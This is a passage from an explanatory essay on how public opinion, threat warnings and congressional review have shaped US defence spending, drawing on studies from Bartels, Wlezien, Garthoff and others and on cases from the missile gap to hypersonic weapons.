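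Bartels then looked at how each district's representative voted in late 1981, when Congress was settling the first full defence budget of Ronald Reagan's presidency. He used three votes: one on an amendment to cut weapons purchases and research by 2 per cent, one on the House's own bill, and one on the larger compromise with the Senate. A member who opposed the cut and supported both bills presumably wanted to spend more than one who supported only the smaller bill. From these votes Bartels estimated, in dollars, the defence budget each member preferred. He allowed for the member's party, taxes and Pentagon spending in the member's state, and how well Reagan had done in the district.

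Each extra point of district opinion was associated with the member preferring a defence budget almost $13 billion larger. National opinion averaged 1.235 points above neutral, and multiplying these two figures gives opinion's contribution to the total budget.

| What made up the FY1982 appropriation | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| FY1981 appropriation | 171.31 |
| Inflation | 12.11 |
| District opinion | 15.89 |
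| Extra response in closely fought districts | 0.38 |
| Seats that changed party | 0.31 |
| Reagan's influence on members | 0.18 |
| Unexplained | –0.48 |
| FY1982 appropriation | 199.69 |

The four political effects add up to almost $17 billion, or about 10 per cent of the previous year's appropriation. Nearly all of it came from members responding to their districts whether or not their seats were at risk. Representatives who had won with 100 per cent of the vote responded about as much as those who had won with 51 per cent. Fear of losing the next election cannot easily explain this. Bartels suggests that some members felt a duty to follow their voters, or had reacted to the same events as their voters.

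The near-perfect fit is partly luck, as Bartels says. His estimate of $12.87 billion per point has a standard error of $5.82 billion. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $1.5 billion to $24 billion per point, which would put opinion's total contribution between roughly $2 billion and $30 billion.

Bartels's $15.89 billion estimate also depends on a large extrapolation from districts to the nation. Members from more hawkish districts wanted to spend more, and Bartels assumes that if national opinion had been neutral, the House as a whole would have wanted correspondingly less. But 107 of the 108 districts favoured an increase, so there were hardly any neutral districts on which to check this assumption.

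Bartels thinks the figure is too low. Congress had already raised the FY1981 budget in response to the same public demand. By late 1981, when members cast these votes, that demand was also weaker than the survey had recorded.

In the 1980 campaign, the Republican platform warned of a threatening Soviet build-up and said the country must "devote the resources essential to catching up". Bartels considers much of the platform's case unsupported, since President Carter's first three defence appropriations had roughly kept pace with inflation. The public also had other reasons for alarm. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a month later. Before these events, a small plurality wanted more defence spending. During the campaign, supporters of an increase outnumbered supporters of a cut by about 40 percentage points. Neither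 event showed that the Soviet Union had more or better weapons, so Bartels's $17 billion estimate reflects public feeling as a whole, and the share due to the gap warning is unknown.

### Public opinion or Soviet spending?

In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, Hartley and Russett (1992) studied public opinion and US military spending over many years. They found that changes in opinion consistently affected changes in spending. Opinion mattered less than either Soviet military spending or the gap between Soviet and American spending, but more than the federal deficit or how hostile or cooperative Soviet behaviour towards the United States was at the time.

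On this evidence, the American government did respond to a gap, at least one measured in money. True Soviet spending was secret, so the government could respond only to estimates of it. Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, therefore built their model around these estimates, along with public opinion. They concluded that the reaction to the estimates caused a very substantial part of the rise in American defence spending after 1978. If so, an estimate that was too high would have raised the American budget just as a real Soviet increase would.

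Bartels credits public opinion with most of the increase in FY1982, one of the years in which Ostrom and Marra credit the Soviet estimate. The two findings are compatible if the estimates alarmed politicians, who then alarmed voters, or if the invasion of Afghanistan made both officials and voters want more defence spending. Adding the two effects together could count the same dollars twice.

Politicians may also create the opinion they later follow. Hartley and Russett looked for evidence that the government systematically manipulated public opinion on military spending and found none. A single campaign could still have worked, because a test for a regular pattern over decades would probably miss one speech or leaked report that changed many minds.

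Higgs and Kilduff (1993) made the boldest claim for the influence of public opinion. They predicted the growth rate of defence spending from the percentage of people who wanted more spending minus the percentage who wanted less, controlling for the share who had no opinion or wanted no change. They reported accurate predictions from the mid-1960s through the 1980s. Brauer (1994), in *Public opinion*, checked the later years and found that from 1986 the model's predictions were often wrong even about the direction of change, and that its average error was larger than before.

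The model had a good chance of fitting past spending even if it was wrong, because its fullest version used eight poll measures, two for each of the previous four years, to explain only 21 years of spending. It probably failed after 1986 partly because it predicted money paid out, and the Pentagon pays for ships and aircraft over several years. In the late 1980s it was still paying for weapons that Congress had approved when the public was keener on defence spending.

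### The thermostat model

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argues that the public responds to spending much as a thermostat responds to temperature. People ask for more when defence spending falls short of what they want, and stop asking once it has risen. Wlezien (2003) sets this out in two equations in *On the Salience of Political Issues*.

Opinion: R = P* – P

Spending: change in P = a + b × (last year's R) + other influences

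P is the actual level of defence spending, and P* is the level the public would like. R is the difference, P* − P, and represents the demand for more spending. A new threat raises P* and therefore R, while higher spending lowers R. In the second equation, b measures how strongly Congress and the president respond to last year's demand, and a is a constant. The other influences include which party holds the White House.

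Few people could name the defence budget they want, so P* can't be observed directly. Wlezien uses the share of Americans who disliked Russia, minus the share who liked it, as a stand-in for the threat. For R he uses net support, the percentage who say the country spends too little on defence minus the percentage who say it spends too much. Data from 1973 to 1994 fit both halves of the model. Net support rose with dislike of Russia and fell when appropriations rose, and appropriations rose after years of high net support.

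Wlezien's earlier *Dynamics of Representation* (1996) found that each extra percentage point of real growth in appropriations lowered net support by 1.9 points. Each extra point of net support raised the next year's growth in appropriations by 0.35 percentage points.

In an invented example, an official report says that a rival is overtaking the United States in some weapon, and net support rises by 20 points. The table applies Wlezien's two numbers and shows only the differences from what would have happened without the report.

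| Year | Net support above normal | Extra growth in spending | Budget (normal = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.7 points | 7.0% | 107.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 points | 2.3% | 109.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 points | 0.8% | 110.4 |

Congress has already voted the budget for year 1, so the alarm has no effect on it. In year 2 spending grows by an extra 7 per cent (20 × 0.35), which lowers net support by 13.3 points (7 × 1.9), from 20 to 6.7. The lower support leads to a smaller increase in year 3, and by year 4 opinion is almost back to normal.

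But the budget is still 10 per cent larger. The public has stopped asking for more because spending rose, and nothing in the model makes it ask for less. Someone who looked only at the year 4 polls might conclude that the warning had worn off.

If the warning turns out to be wrong and the public learns this in year 3, the 20 points disappear from the demand. Net support drops to nearly 18 points below normal, spending falls by about 6 per cent in year 4, and the budget ends up less than 3 per cent above where it started. So in this model, the lasting cost of a false alarm depends mainly on whether the correction reaches as many people as the alarm did.

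The real numbers are less certain than the example suggests because they come from about twenty years, one country and one main rival. They also include an unusual year, 1982, when appropriations rose sharply and net support collapsed. When Wlezien allowed for that year separately, the cooling effect shrank from 1.9 points to about 1.6, so the effect did not depend on 1982 alone.

The same public mood also produced different budgets under different presidents. When the threat was unchanged, the public was content with defence spending growth of about 3.7 per cent a year after inflation. Wlezien's equation implies that a Republican president and Congress would deliver that growth even with net support at –10, while the same growth under a Democratic president would require net support of about +20.

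Wlezien's results also differ from Hartley and Russett's on how much a rival's military spending directly affects the budget. Hartley and Russett found a strong effect, but when Wlezien added Soviet military spending to the budget equation, it explained little. In his model, a rival affects the budget mostly through how threatened Americans feel. This matters for capability-gap warnings because, if Wlezien is right, a frightening event can raise the budget even if the rival's forces have not grown. The two studies used different measures, and the abstracts and equations alone do not settle which is right.

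Wlezien found that the share of people who call defence the country's most important problem is a poor guide for judging a warning. People name defence less often when the economy is bad, even if their view of defence has not changed. Dislike of Russia and the state of the economy together accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding the answers to the thermostat model did not improve it.

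### Newspapers as the signal

For the thermostat to work, people need to know roughly whether defence spending has gone up or down, but few read budget documents. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019), in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, tested whether newspapers could supply this information. They collected more than 600,000 defence articles published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1980 and 2015. They used a computer program to find sentences that contained both a spending word and a direction word, such as "spend" and "more". For each year, they subtracted the number of downward mentions from the number of upward ones.

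Newspaper coverage followed actual appropriations fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match), but it pointed the wrong way in 7 of 36 years. In surveys from 1982 to 1992, people were more likely to think that the government was increasing defence spending where the coverage over the years had pointed upward, which suggests that readers noticed it. The effect was strong among those who often read newspapers and watched television news, and indistinguishable from zero among those who hardly did either.

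Neuner and colleagues split the coverage into the part that matched real spending and the part that did not. The first part lowered the public's demand for more spending, as the thermostat model predicts, but the second raised it. They suggest the second part reflects other things that make people want more defence, such as threats to national security.

Capability-gap warnings may well be part of this coverage. The program would count both a general's statement that the country must spend more and a report that Congress had voted to spend more as upward mentions, although only the vote would satisfy a demand for more spending. The study did not separate warnings from other coverage, so it does not show how much of the effect they caused.

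### What Congress changes line by line

None of this research covers what the money buys. Kanter (1972), in *Congress and the Defense Budget*, examined 28 budget lines for FY1960 to FY1970 and found that small changes in the president's defence total hid larger changes to individual lines. Because the total changed so little, many people in the 1960s thought Congress hardly looked at what the money bought. Congress concentrated on weapons procurement and on research and development. It left lines in those two categories unchanged less than half as often as it would have if it had spread its attention evenly. Kanter concluded that members cared about the content of defence programmes as well as the cost.

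Review became much more detailed over the next two decades. Masiello reproduces the Pentagon comptroller's counts of how many budget lines Congress raised or cut. For comparison, the last column below shows the net change Congress made to the requested total, calculated from Masiello's figures.

| Fiscal year | Lines changed in authorization | Lines changed in appropriations | Net change to the total |
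|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 180 | 650 | –7.9% |
| 1976 | 222 | 1,032 | –7.6% |
| 1978 | 270 | 1,183 | –2.4% |
| 1982 | 339 | 1,119 | –0.5% |
| 1985 | 1,315 | 1,848 | –6.1% |
| 1986 | 1,145 | 2,156 | –7.5% |
| 1990 | 776 | 1,128 | – |

Congress made more than three times as many changes to the appropriations bills in FY1986 as in FY1970, but the net cut was almost the same size. In FY1982, the year Bartels studied, Congress changed more than 1,100 lines and left the total within 1 per cent of the request. This is the best evidence that the amount of detailed review and the budget total can change independently. Part of the rise in the authorization column occurred because the armed services committees began to authorize operations and maintenance, and later ammunition.

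Reforms in the early 1970s made the extra work possible. Congress opened more hearings to the public, gave subcommittees their own staff and budgets, and set up the Congressional Budget Office. Members outside the committees also became more active. In the House, floor amendments to the defence authorization rose from an average of 20 a year in 1970–76 to 75 a year in 1980–86. Most amendments fail, so this increase overstates their effect on the budget.

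In articles from 1987 and 1988, which Masiello draws on, the political scientist James Lindsay described how Congress's detailed review of the defence budget had expanded. Annual authorization of weapons began in 1961 with a short list that included aircraft and missiles, and by the late 1980s it covered nearly the whole budget. The appropriations committees had meanwhile started to hold hearings on policy as well as cost. Lindsay also thought that some members took part to secure jobs in their districts, because civilian programmes had less money to offer. A committee may therefore change a budget line because it found a bad programme or because a member wanted to keep a factory open, and counts of changed lines do not distinguish the two.

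Reviewers also depend on information from the people they review. According to Masiello, the armed services and the defense secretary's office supply most of the information that Congress uses to judge defence policy. A committee can question a bomber closely and still have to rely on the Air Force's estimate of the enemy's air defences. According to a report that Kanter quotes, the Senate Appropriations Committee's 1961 decisions on long-range bombers matched General Curtis LeMay's recommendations almost exactly. The committee's review was detailed, but it can hardly have been an independent check on LeMay.

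Congress has continued to review the defence budget in detail. CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defence budgets, titled its chapter on congressional changes from FY2016 to FY2023 "Preoccupied with Procurement". A Hoover Institution chapter quotes Ash Carter, defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, complaining of "a preposterous level of micromanagement".

### How much of a cut is real?

A cut in a budget line does not always mean that the Pentagon buys less. In *An Analysis of Congressional Reductions in the Defense Budget*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Cronin (1976) sorted all the cuts from FY1971 to FY1976. They totalled $33.3 billion, or 6.3 per cent of the administration's request.

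| Kind of cut | Share of the total cut |
|---|---|
| Substantive: weapons, operations, research, military pay | 40.7% |
| Non-critical: public affairs, some travel and training | 7.5% |
| Postponed to a later year | 17.8% |
| Financial adjustments | 34.0% |

A financial adjustment could reduce a budget request without changing the programme. If the army asked for $100 million for aircraft, Congress might vote $80 million and let it use $20 million left over from earlier years. The army would still have $100 million, but the Pentagon's tables would record a $20 million cut. In FY1976 the navy wanted $2.1 billion to cover rising costs on ships it had already ordered. Congress voted about $900 million, the amount due that year, although it would almost certainly have to pay the rest later.

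As in the decade Kanter studied, Congress concentrated its cuts on procurement, which it reduced by 12.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for military personnel. Less than a quarter of the procurement cut was substantive. About half was financial adjustment, and most of the rest was postponement. Cronin counted doubtful cases as substantive, so the true share was probably lower. Officials may also have padded their requests because they expected cuts, but Cronin could not measure this padding.

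Substantive cuts therefore came to about 2.6 per cent of what the administration requested over the six years. Bartels estimates that public opinion added about 10 per cent in a single year. The comparison favours opinion, because Bartels chose a year of exceptional public demand for defence spending. However, not all the substantive cuts came from careful review. In FY1975 about 60 per cent of them were in military aid, including aid to South Vietnam and Cambodia, and Congress was tired of the war by then.

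### The Manhattan Project

*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) describes how the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, got its money with almost no review and no public debate. The project began partly from a fear that Nazi Germany might be ahead. This capability-gap warning was secret, and voters could not have a view on the weapon because they did not know about it.

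At first the army paid for the project with money Congress had already voted for other purposes, mainly engineering work and speeding up production. For FY1945 and FY1946 it needed new money, and officials hid the amounts in other army requests. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush briefed seven congressional leaders, three in the House and four in the Senate, on the science, the cost and the likely schedule.

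The House leaders agreed to the spending and promised to protect it. The army would tell Speaker Sam Rayburn where in the bill it had put the money, and he and the two other leaders would ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Senator Millard Tydings later recalled that Marshall once asked the committee for a billion dollars and asked it not to inquire what the money was for, and that the committee wanted to know only whether a billion would be enough.

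One senator, Harry Truman, came close to a real review of the Manhattan Project's spending. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in the war effort and began to look into the project, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to leave it until after the war. Truman learned what the money was for when he became president.

By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had received about $2.3 billion, roughly a sixth of what Truman would request for the entire armed forces in FY1950. The wartime mood made it possible to keep the project secret, though it was not why the bomb was chosen. Congress was voting the army such enormous sums that a billion dollars could pass without an argument. The seven congressional leaders also trusted Stimson, which Bush thought was the main reason Congress agreed.

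The project succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that urgent technology needs money without questions, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Secret programmes that fail seldom become famous, and secrecy can protect bad programmes as well as good ones. In the 1980s the Pentagon's secret budget grew much faster than the rest of defence spending. According to Masiello, Representative John Dingell said that mismanagement was flourishing there for lack of oversight, and Senator Barry Goldwater replied that his committee oversaw the programmes adequately. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

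### Where the division breaks down

The evidence from FY1960 to FY1990 broadly supports the view that general political feeling changes the size of the defence budget, while detailed review changes what it is spent on. The exception is when the public has strong feelings about a single weapon, as happened with the neutron bomb, where those feelings decided the programme's fate. In the late 1970s President Carter considered producing the bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. Before he had decided, the press presented it as immoral. There was public opposition in the United States and disagreement with the European allies. Congress voted not to fund further development unless the Europeans agreed to host the bomb, and Carter dropped it.

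Political mood can also change both the size of the defence budget and what it buys. In 1980, with American hostages in Iran and Soviet troops in Afghanistan, Congress funded a large nuclear aircraft carrier of the kind Carter had earlier vetoed. The FY1981 appropriation was $5.2 billion above the administration's request. Voters who simply wanted a stronger defence had no view on how many carriers that required, but the mood gave members of Congress who had long wanted the carrier a chance to fund it.

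Committees sometimes change the total defence budget. Congress added money for bombers in 1956, but the House cut the budget in 1957 after its appropriations committee reviewed the estimates. A committee that finds enough overpriced or delayed programmes can lower the total without any change in public feeling, if it does not spend the savings on other defence programmes.

The programmes approved in one year also help set the budget totals of later years. Much of the FY1982 increase went into large new weapons programmes, which, as Bartels notes, would take several years to pay for. By the time those payments came due, the public had lost its enthusiasm for defence spending, and from FY1986 Congress was cutting the defence budget in real terms because of the federal deficit. Cancelling a half-built ship wastes the money already spent on it, so a short period of alarm can commit funds for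 a decade. Closer review in the first year might have limited these commitments, but members of Congress were most eager to spend then.

The division depends on Congress following its own procedure. Members normally receive tables showing how a defence bill divides the money among programmes, which they can study before they vote. For FY2025 Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, and members voted on the total without the tables. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *FY25 Congressional Pentagon Budget Increases* (2025) reports that the tables came a week later, in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from the chairs of the two defence appropriations subcommittees, Representative Ken Calvert and Senator Mitch McConnell. The chairs said the tables indicated what Congress intended. The FY2027 dispute over reconciliation was again partly about how much defence money should bypass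 the ordinary committees.

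## Why do gap warnings so often overstate the gap, and when have they been right?

Gap warnings tend to overstate the gap because the people who issue them usually lose less by exaggerating a threat than by missing one. Secrecy then keeps many of the corrections from the public. But for most of the 1960s, American officials forecast too few Soviet missiles, and Russia and China did field hypersonic weapons before the United States.

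### Why the estimates run high

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how American analysts during the Cold War thought that underestimating the Soviet Union could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only bring "over insurance". So they leaned towards the worst case they found plausible. Nobody directly asked whether policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Between 1946 and 1952, their agencies kept estimating that the Soviet Union would be able to attack in about one and a half to two years.

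The armed services also gained from high estimates of Soviet strength. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had 3,624,000 men. The American estimate was 4,325,000. When the CIA's director asked for a fresh look, each service counted the men in its Soviet counterpart, and the total went up. The CIA then pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, and often they could not. By May all of them had accepted Khrushchev's figure as substantially correct. Garthoff points out that the Air Force had naturally concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, so their errors need not have been dishonest. Companies can have a similar interest in high estimates. Thielmann of the Arms Control Association notes that the government often hires firms to assess foreign missile defences that the same firms could win contracts to counter.

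Careful analysts give a range, but readers can quote whichever end suits them. In 1970 the American agencies said the Soviet Union might eventually have between 1,350 and 2,100 ICBMs. A senator could accurately cite either figure, depending on whether he wanted more American missiles. The Soviet force levelled off at 1,601.

Forecasts that look reasonable individually can also add up to an unreasonable total. In 1982, CIA analysts noticed that the Soviet Union could not afford everything the agencies expected it to build without a huge and unlikely rise in spending. Even the low version of the overall forecast was too high, but the analysts could not tell which programmes to remove. In 1986 Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, proposed a footnote explaining the problem. The estimate went out without it, and the overestimates continued.

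Rivals may encourage these errors, because a country that is behind has good reason to bluff. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was whether Americans believed in Soviet power. But his manpower figure was accurate, so an analyst can't discount everything a rival claims.

Corrections seldom get as much publicity as the warnings did. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American officials warned of a "spending gap" because the CIA estimated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The CIA reported this to a congressional committee in 1983 with little publicity, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger stopped mentioning the subject. Under the thermostat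 model of public opinion, such a quiet correction leaves most of the extra spending in place.

### How much a warning should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should raise the estimated chance that a gap is real:

Chance the gap is real, given a warning = (chance of a warning if it is real × prior chance it is real) ÷ overall chance of a warning

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 suspected gaps are real. An interested source, such as a service that wants a new bomber, warns about 90 per cent of the real gaps and 60 per cent of the false ones. A more careful source also warns about 90 per cent of the real gaps, but only 10 per cent of the false ones.

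| Out of 100 suspected gaps | Interested source | Careful source |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 real gaps | 18 | 18 |
| Warnings about the 80 false gaps | 48 | 8 |
| Chance the gap is real after a warning | 18 ÷ 66 = 27% | 18 ÷ 26 = 69% |
| Chance the gap is real if there is no warning | 2 ÷ 34 = 6% | 2 ÷ 74 = 3% |

A warning from the source with a stake in the outcome raises the chance that the gap is real only from 20 to 27 per cent. Both sources catch the same number of real gaps, so a legislator cannot tell them apart by their past successes alone and also needs to know how often each has raised a false alarm.

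A second warning, from a source with an equal stake in the gap, raises the chance that the gap is real to 36 per cent, provided the two sources judged the evidence independently. If both relied on the same satellite photographs, the second warning raises it by less. A source with a stake is most informative when it does not warn. If an air force that wants bombers denies there is a bomber gap, there probably isn't one.

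### The forecasts that ran too low

By the early 1970s, many critics of the Pentagon believed it always overestimated the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested this belief on 51 forecasts that American defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. He compared each forecast with the number of missiles or bombers the Soviets had deployed by the target date.

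| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Top of the range was high enough | Midpoint as a share of the real number, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

The ICBM forecasts were less accurate than the table suggests, because the Soviets had already built or started many of the launchers when officials made the forecasts. If we count only launchers begun after that, the real increase was about three times the midpoint of the forecasts.

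The secret intelligence estimates were also too low. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, and the Air Force, usually the most alarmed, expected 600 to 900, but the actual number was 1,371.

Wohlstetter thinks embarrassment over the missile gap pushed officials to the opposite extreme, so that they underestimated Soviet missile numbers. Many Americans also assumed that the Soviets needed only enough missiles, perhaps 200, to destroy some American cities. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. When Soviet construction paused, sometimes perhaps because of bad weather, commentators said the programme was levelling off.

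The agencies had also underestimated part of the Soviet arsenal during the missile gap itself. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach America's allies in Europe but not the United States. It built 709. At the same time, the agencies overestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States.

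Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts cover the same few Soviet programmes year after year, so they are not independent tests, and one wrong assumption could account for most of the misses. They also begin after the worst of the missile gap forecasts. Even so, they refute the claim that American officials always overestimated.

### Team B and the "window of vulnerability"

The low forecasts of the 1960s helped cause the next alarm, because the Soviet build-up surprised people who had relied on them. In 1976, members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence thought the official estimates were complacent. They persuaded CIA director George Bush to let a panel of outside experts see the secret evidence and write their own assessment. The panel, called Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviets might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years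 to challenge vital Western interests directly. Someone soon leaked its main conclusions to the press.

Related warnings concerned a "window of vulnerability". According to the argument, as summarized in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of their own 1,400. The United States would not have new missiles to restore the balance until the mid to late 1980s, and the Soviets could exploit their advantage until then.

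The claim depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, because ICBMs sat in reinforced underground silos that only a close hit would destroy. Analysts measure accuracy by the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. American intelligence put this at 220 to 280 metres for the new Soviet missiles, but Soviet records that Podvig examined after the Cold War give 350 to 400 metres. He calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American analysts had credited it with ten years earlier.

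Team B overstated the Soviet threat in other ways too. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines, and treated that absence as ominous. It also described a relentless build-up just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending.

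The United States responded with the MX, a large new ICBM, and the Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against missiles. Podvig thinks the vulnerability argument opened the way for all three. It is less clear how much Team B contributed. Garthoff says it had little direct effect on the official estimates, and that estimates of Soviet accuracy rose because of Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978. Podvig thinks Team B had more influence. Its leaked conclusions could also have swayed politicians without changing any estimate. In the same years, the crises in Iran and Afghanistan raised support for defence spending.

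Team B had a point about the CIA's analytical methods. A later internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's chapter, thought the exercise useful because it forced analysts to confront ideas they disliked. Team B may have improved the debate even though it got the bomber numbers wrong, but voters and legislators heard its alarming conclusions, and few of them would have followed an argument about analytical method.

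In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft pointed out that the United States also had bombers and submarines so that it could survive the loss of its ICBMs. The commission still used the old, alarming figures for Soviet accuracy, so its argument did not depend on the later correction. The agencies revised those figures in early 1984 and, in their next estimate, moved the danger to the early 1990s. By then, work on the new American weapons was well under way.

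### The Rumsfeld Commission and missile defence

In 1995 American intelligence agencies forecast that no new country would be able to hit the 48 contiguous states with a long-range missile within 15 years. Critics in Congress thought this complacent, and the defence authorization act for FY1997 created a commission, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, to examine the threat.

The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) concluded that a country already producing missiles based on the Soviet Scud could test an ICBM about five years after deciding to build one, and that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commission applied the five-year figure to Iran and estimated that Iraq would need ten years once the United Nations lifted its controls. It said that North Korea could test a long-range missile within six months of judging it ready.

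All nine members agreed on the finding, although they disagreed about what the United States should do. A defender of the commission told PBS that it had five Republicans and four Democrats, several of them sceptical about missile defence. This is a reason to take the finding more seriously than a warning from a missile-defence contractor.

The wording made the finding hard to test. The five years began with a secret decision, so if no missile appeared, a defender could say that the country had not yet decided. The CIA thought the threat would probably not emerge for a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. Both views could be true, because the commission described what a country could do and the CIA described what it probably would do. Advocates of missile defence still presented the report as proof of a clear and present danger, as Spurgeon Keeny complained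 in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap* (1998).

The agencies' own 1999 estimate included both possible and "most likely" forecasts, but its key judgments opened with what could happen, including an Iranian ICBM test in the second half of the next decade. Thielmann criticizes this choice, and had also objected that the commission favoured unlikely worst cases over the judgement of intelligence professionals.

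Missile-defence funding rose after the commission's report, but not immediately and not only because of it. On 31 August 1998, six weeks after the report, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In January 1999 Defense Secretary William Cohen added $6.6 billion to the multi-year plan for a national missile defence. Total missile-defence funding was still a little under $4 billion in FY2000, about the same as in FY1998. It reached nearly $8 billion in FY2002, the first full budget under President George W. Bush, whose defense secretary was Rumsfeld. The commission probably helped make the case for more spending, but the largest increase came only after people who already favoured missile defence had taken office.

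North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. Iran had not tested one by then, and the American-led invasion of 2003 had ended any Iraqi programme. The 1995 forecast therefore held for its full 15 years. The commission was right that North Korea was working towards such a missile. Defences take many years to develop, so some early spending was reasonable even on the slower timetable.

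### Hypersonic weapons: a real lead

Hypersonic weapons fly at least five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. One type, the glide vehicle, is launched by a rocket and then glides to its target. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States had neither comparable weapons nor defences against Russian and Chinese ones. The defence authorization for fiscal year 2019 sped up the American programmes.

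The warning was right about who had hypersonic weapons first. In December 2019 Russia announced that it had activated two missiles carrying its nuclear-armed Avangard glider, and China has deployed a medium-range missile, the DF-17, that can carry a hypersonic glider. In *Hypersonic Weapons*, Sayler (2024) describes earlier American funding as "relatively restrained" and links the growing interest of Congress and the Pentagon partly to Russian and Chinese advances. The figures below for the Pentagon's later requests come from Sayler and from the Congressional Research Service, for which she writes.

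| Fiscal year | Requested for hypersonic weapons or research |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.8 billion |
| 2023 | $4.7 billion |
| 2024 | No separate figure |
| 2025 | $6.9 billion |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion |
| 2027 | No total |

The US hypersonic funding request fell by 43 per cent in FY2026, although Russia and China still had their weapons. *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) reports FY2027 programme figures for the four main missiles that add up to about $4.8 billion, compared with $3.1 billion the year before. Outsiders will find the Air Force's share harder to judge because the service now withholds the number of hypersonic missiles it plans to buy.

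The lead was real, but it did not show what the United States should buy. In early 2024, nearly six years after Griffin's testimony, the Pentagon was still building prototypes and had not decided to acquire hypersonic weapons. Sayler suggests it may not have approved a mission for them. In March 2026, a general said the army's first battery was "very close" to having all its missiles and equipment.

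The army now plans to buy 4,500 missiles by FY2031 for $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. Liang puts the current cost at roughly $39 million each. At that price, the order would cost about $175 billion. Unless the price falls dramatically, the army will have to change the plan.

Experts also disagree about how much the lead matters. Gliders are no faster than ordinary long-range missiles, which Russia could already use to hit the United States. Their advantage is that they can steer around defences. Russia and China seem to want them mainly because they worry about American missile defences, whereas the Pentagon wants them for non-nuclear strikes on well-defended targets in regional wars. A glider without a nuclear warhead must be more accurate, so the American weapons are harder to build, which explains some of the delay.

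In 2018 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had developed its hypersonic gliders because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002. If he was telling the truth, American missile defence, which the 1998 warning had helped to promote, helped to create the hypersonic gap of 2018. The Pentagon is now developing the Golden Dome missile defence system partly to stop hypersonic weapons. But Putin had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, and some American analysts note that Russia could use its Avangard glider in a first strike even if the United States had no missile defences.

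### Is overspending the cheaper mistake?

People who defend high estimates often compare defence to insurance: a country that buys too many missiles wastes money, but one that buys too few may lose a war. In its simplest form, the argument is that a programme is worth buying if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the gap is real, L is the loss the programme would prevent if it is, and C is the programme's cost. Take an invented $10 billion programme. After the interested source's warning in the earlier example, p is 27 per cent, so the programme is worth buying if it would prevent a loss of more than about $37 billion. After the careful source's warning, a loss of more than about $14 billion is enough. The cost of a major war would far exceed either figure, so even a doubtful warning can justify some spending.

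But the formula assumes that the programme works. If it has only a one-in-four chance of working, the $37 billion rises to about $147 billion. The formula also treats each programme separately. The possible loss from a nuclear war is so large that the same reasoning would justify almost any weapon connected with one, and no country can buy them all. Money spent on a false gap therefore leaves less for other needs, perhaps including defence against a real gap.

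Unlike a fire, a rival may also react to the precautions taken against it. Garthoff found that American analysts almost never considered that Soviet forces might partly be a response to American ones. If each side builds against the other's worst case, both can spend more and end up no safer. Wohlstetter denies that this must lead to an endless spiral, and notes that American spending on long-range nuclear forces fell after 1961. He also points out that an exaggerated threat can discourage spending, because a defence that would have worked can look futile if the rival seems able to overwhelm it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed a large missile-defence system in the 1960s on the grounds that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it.

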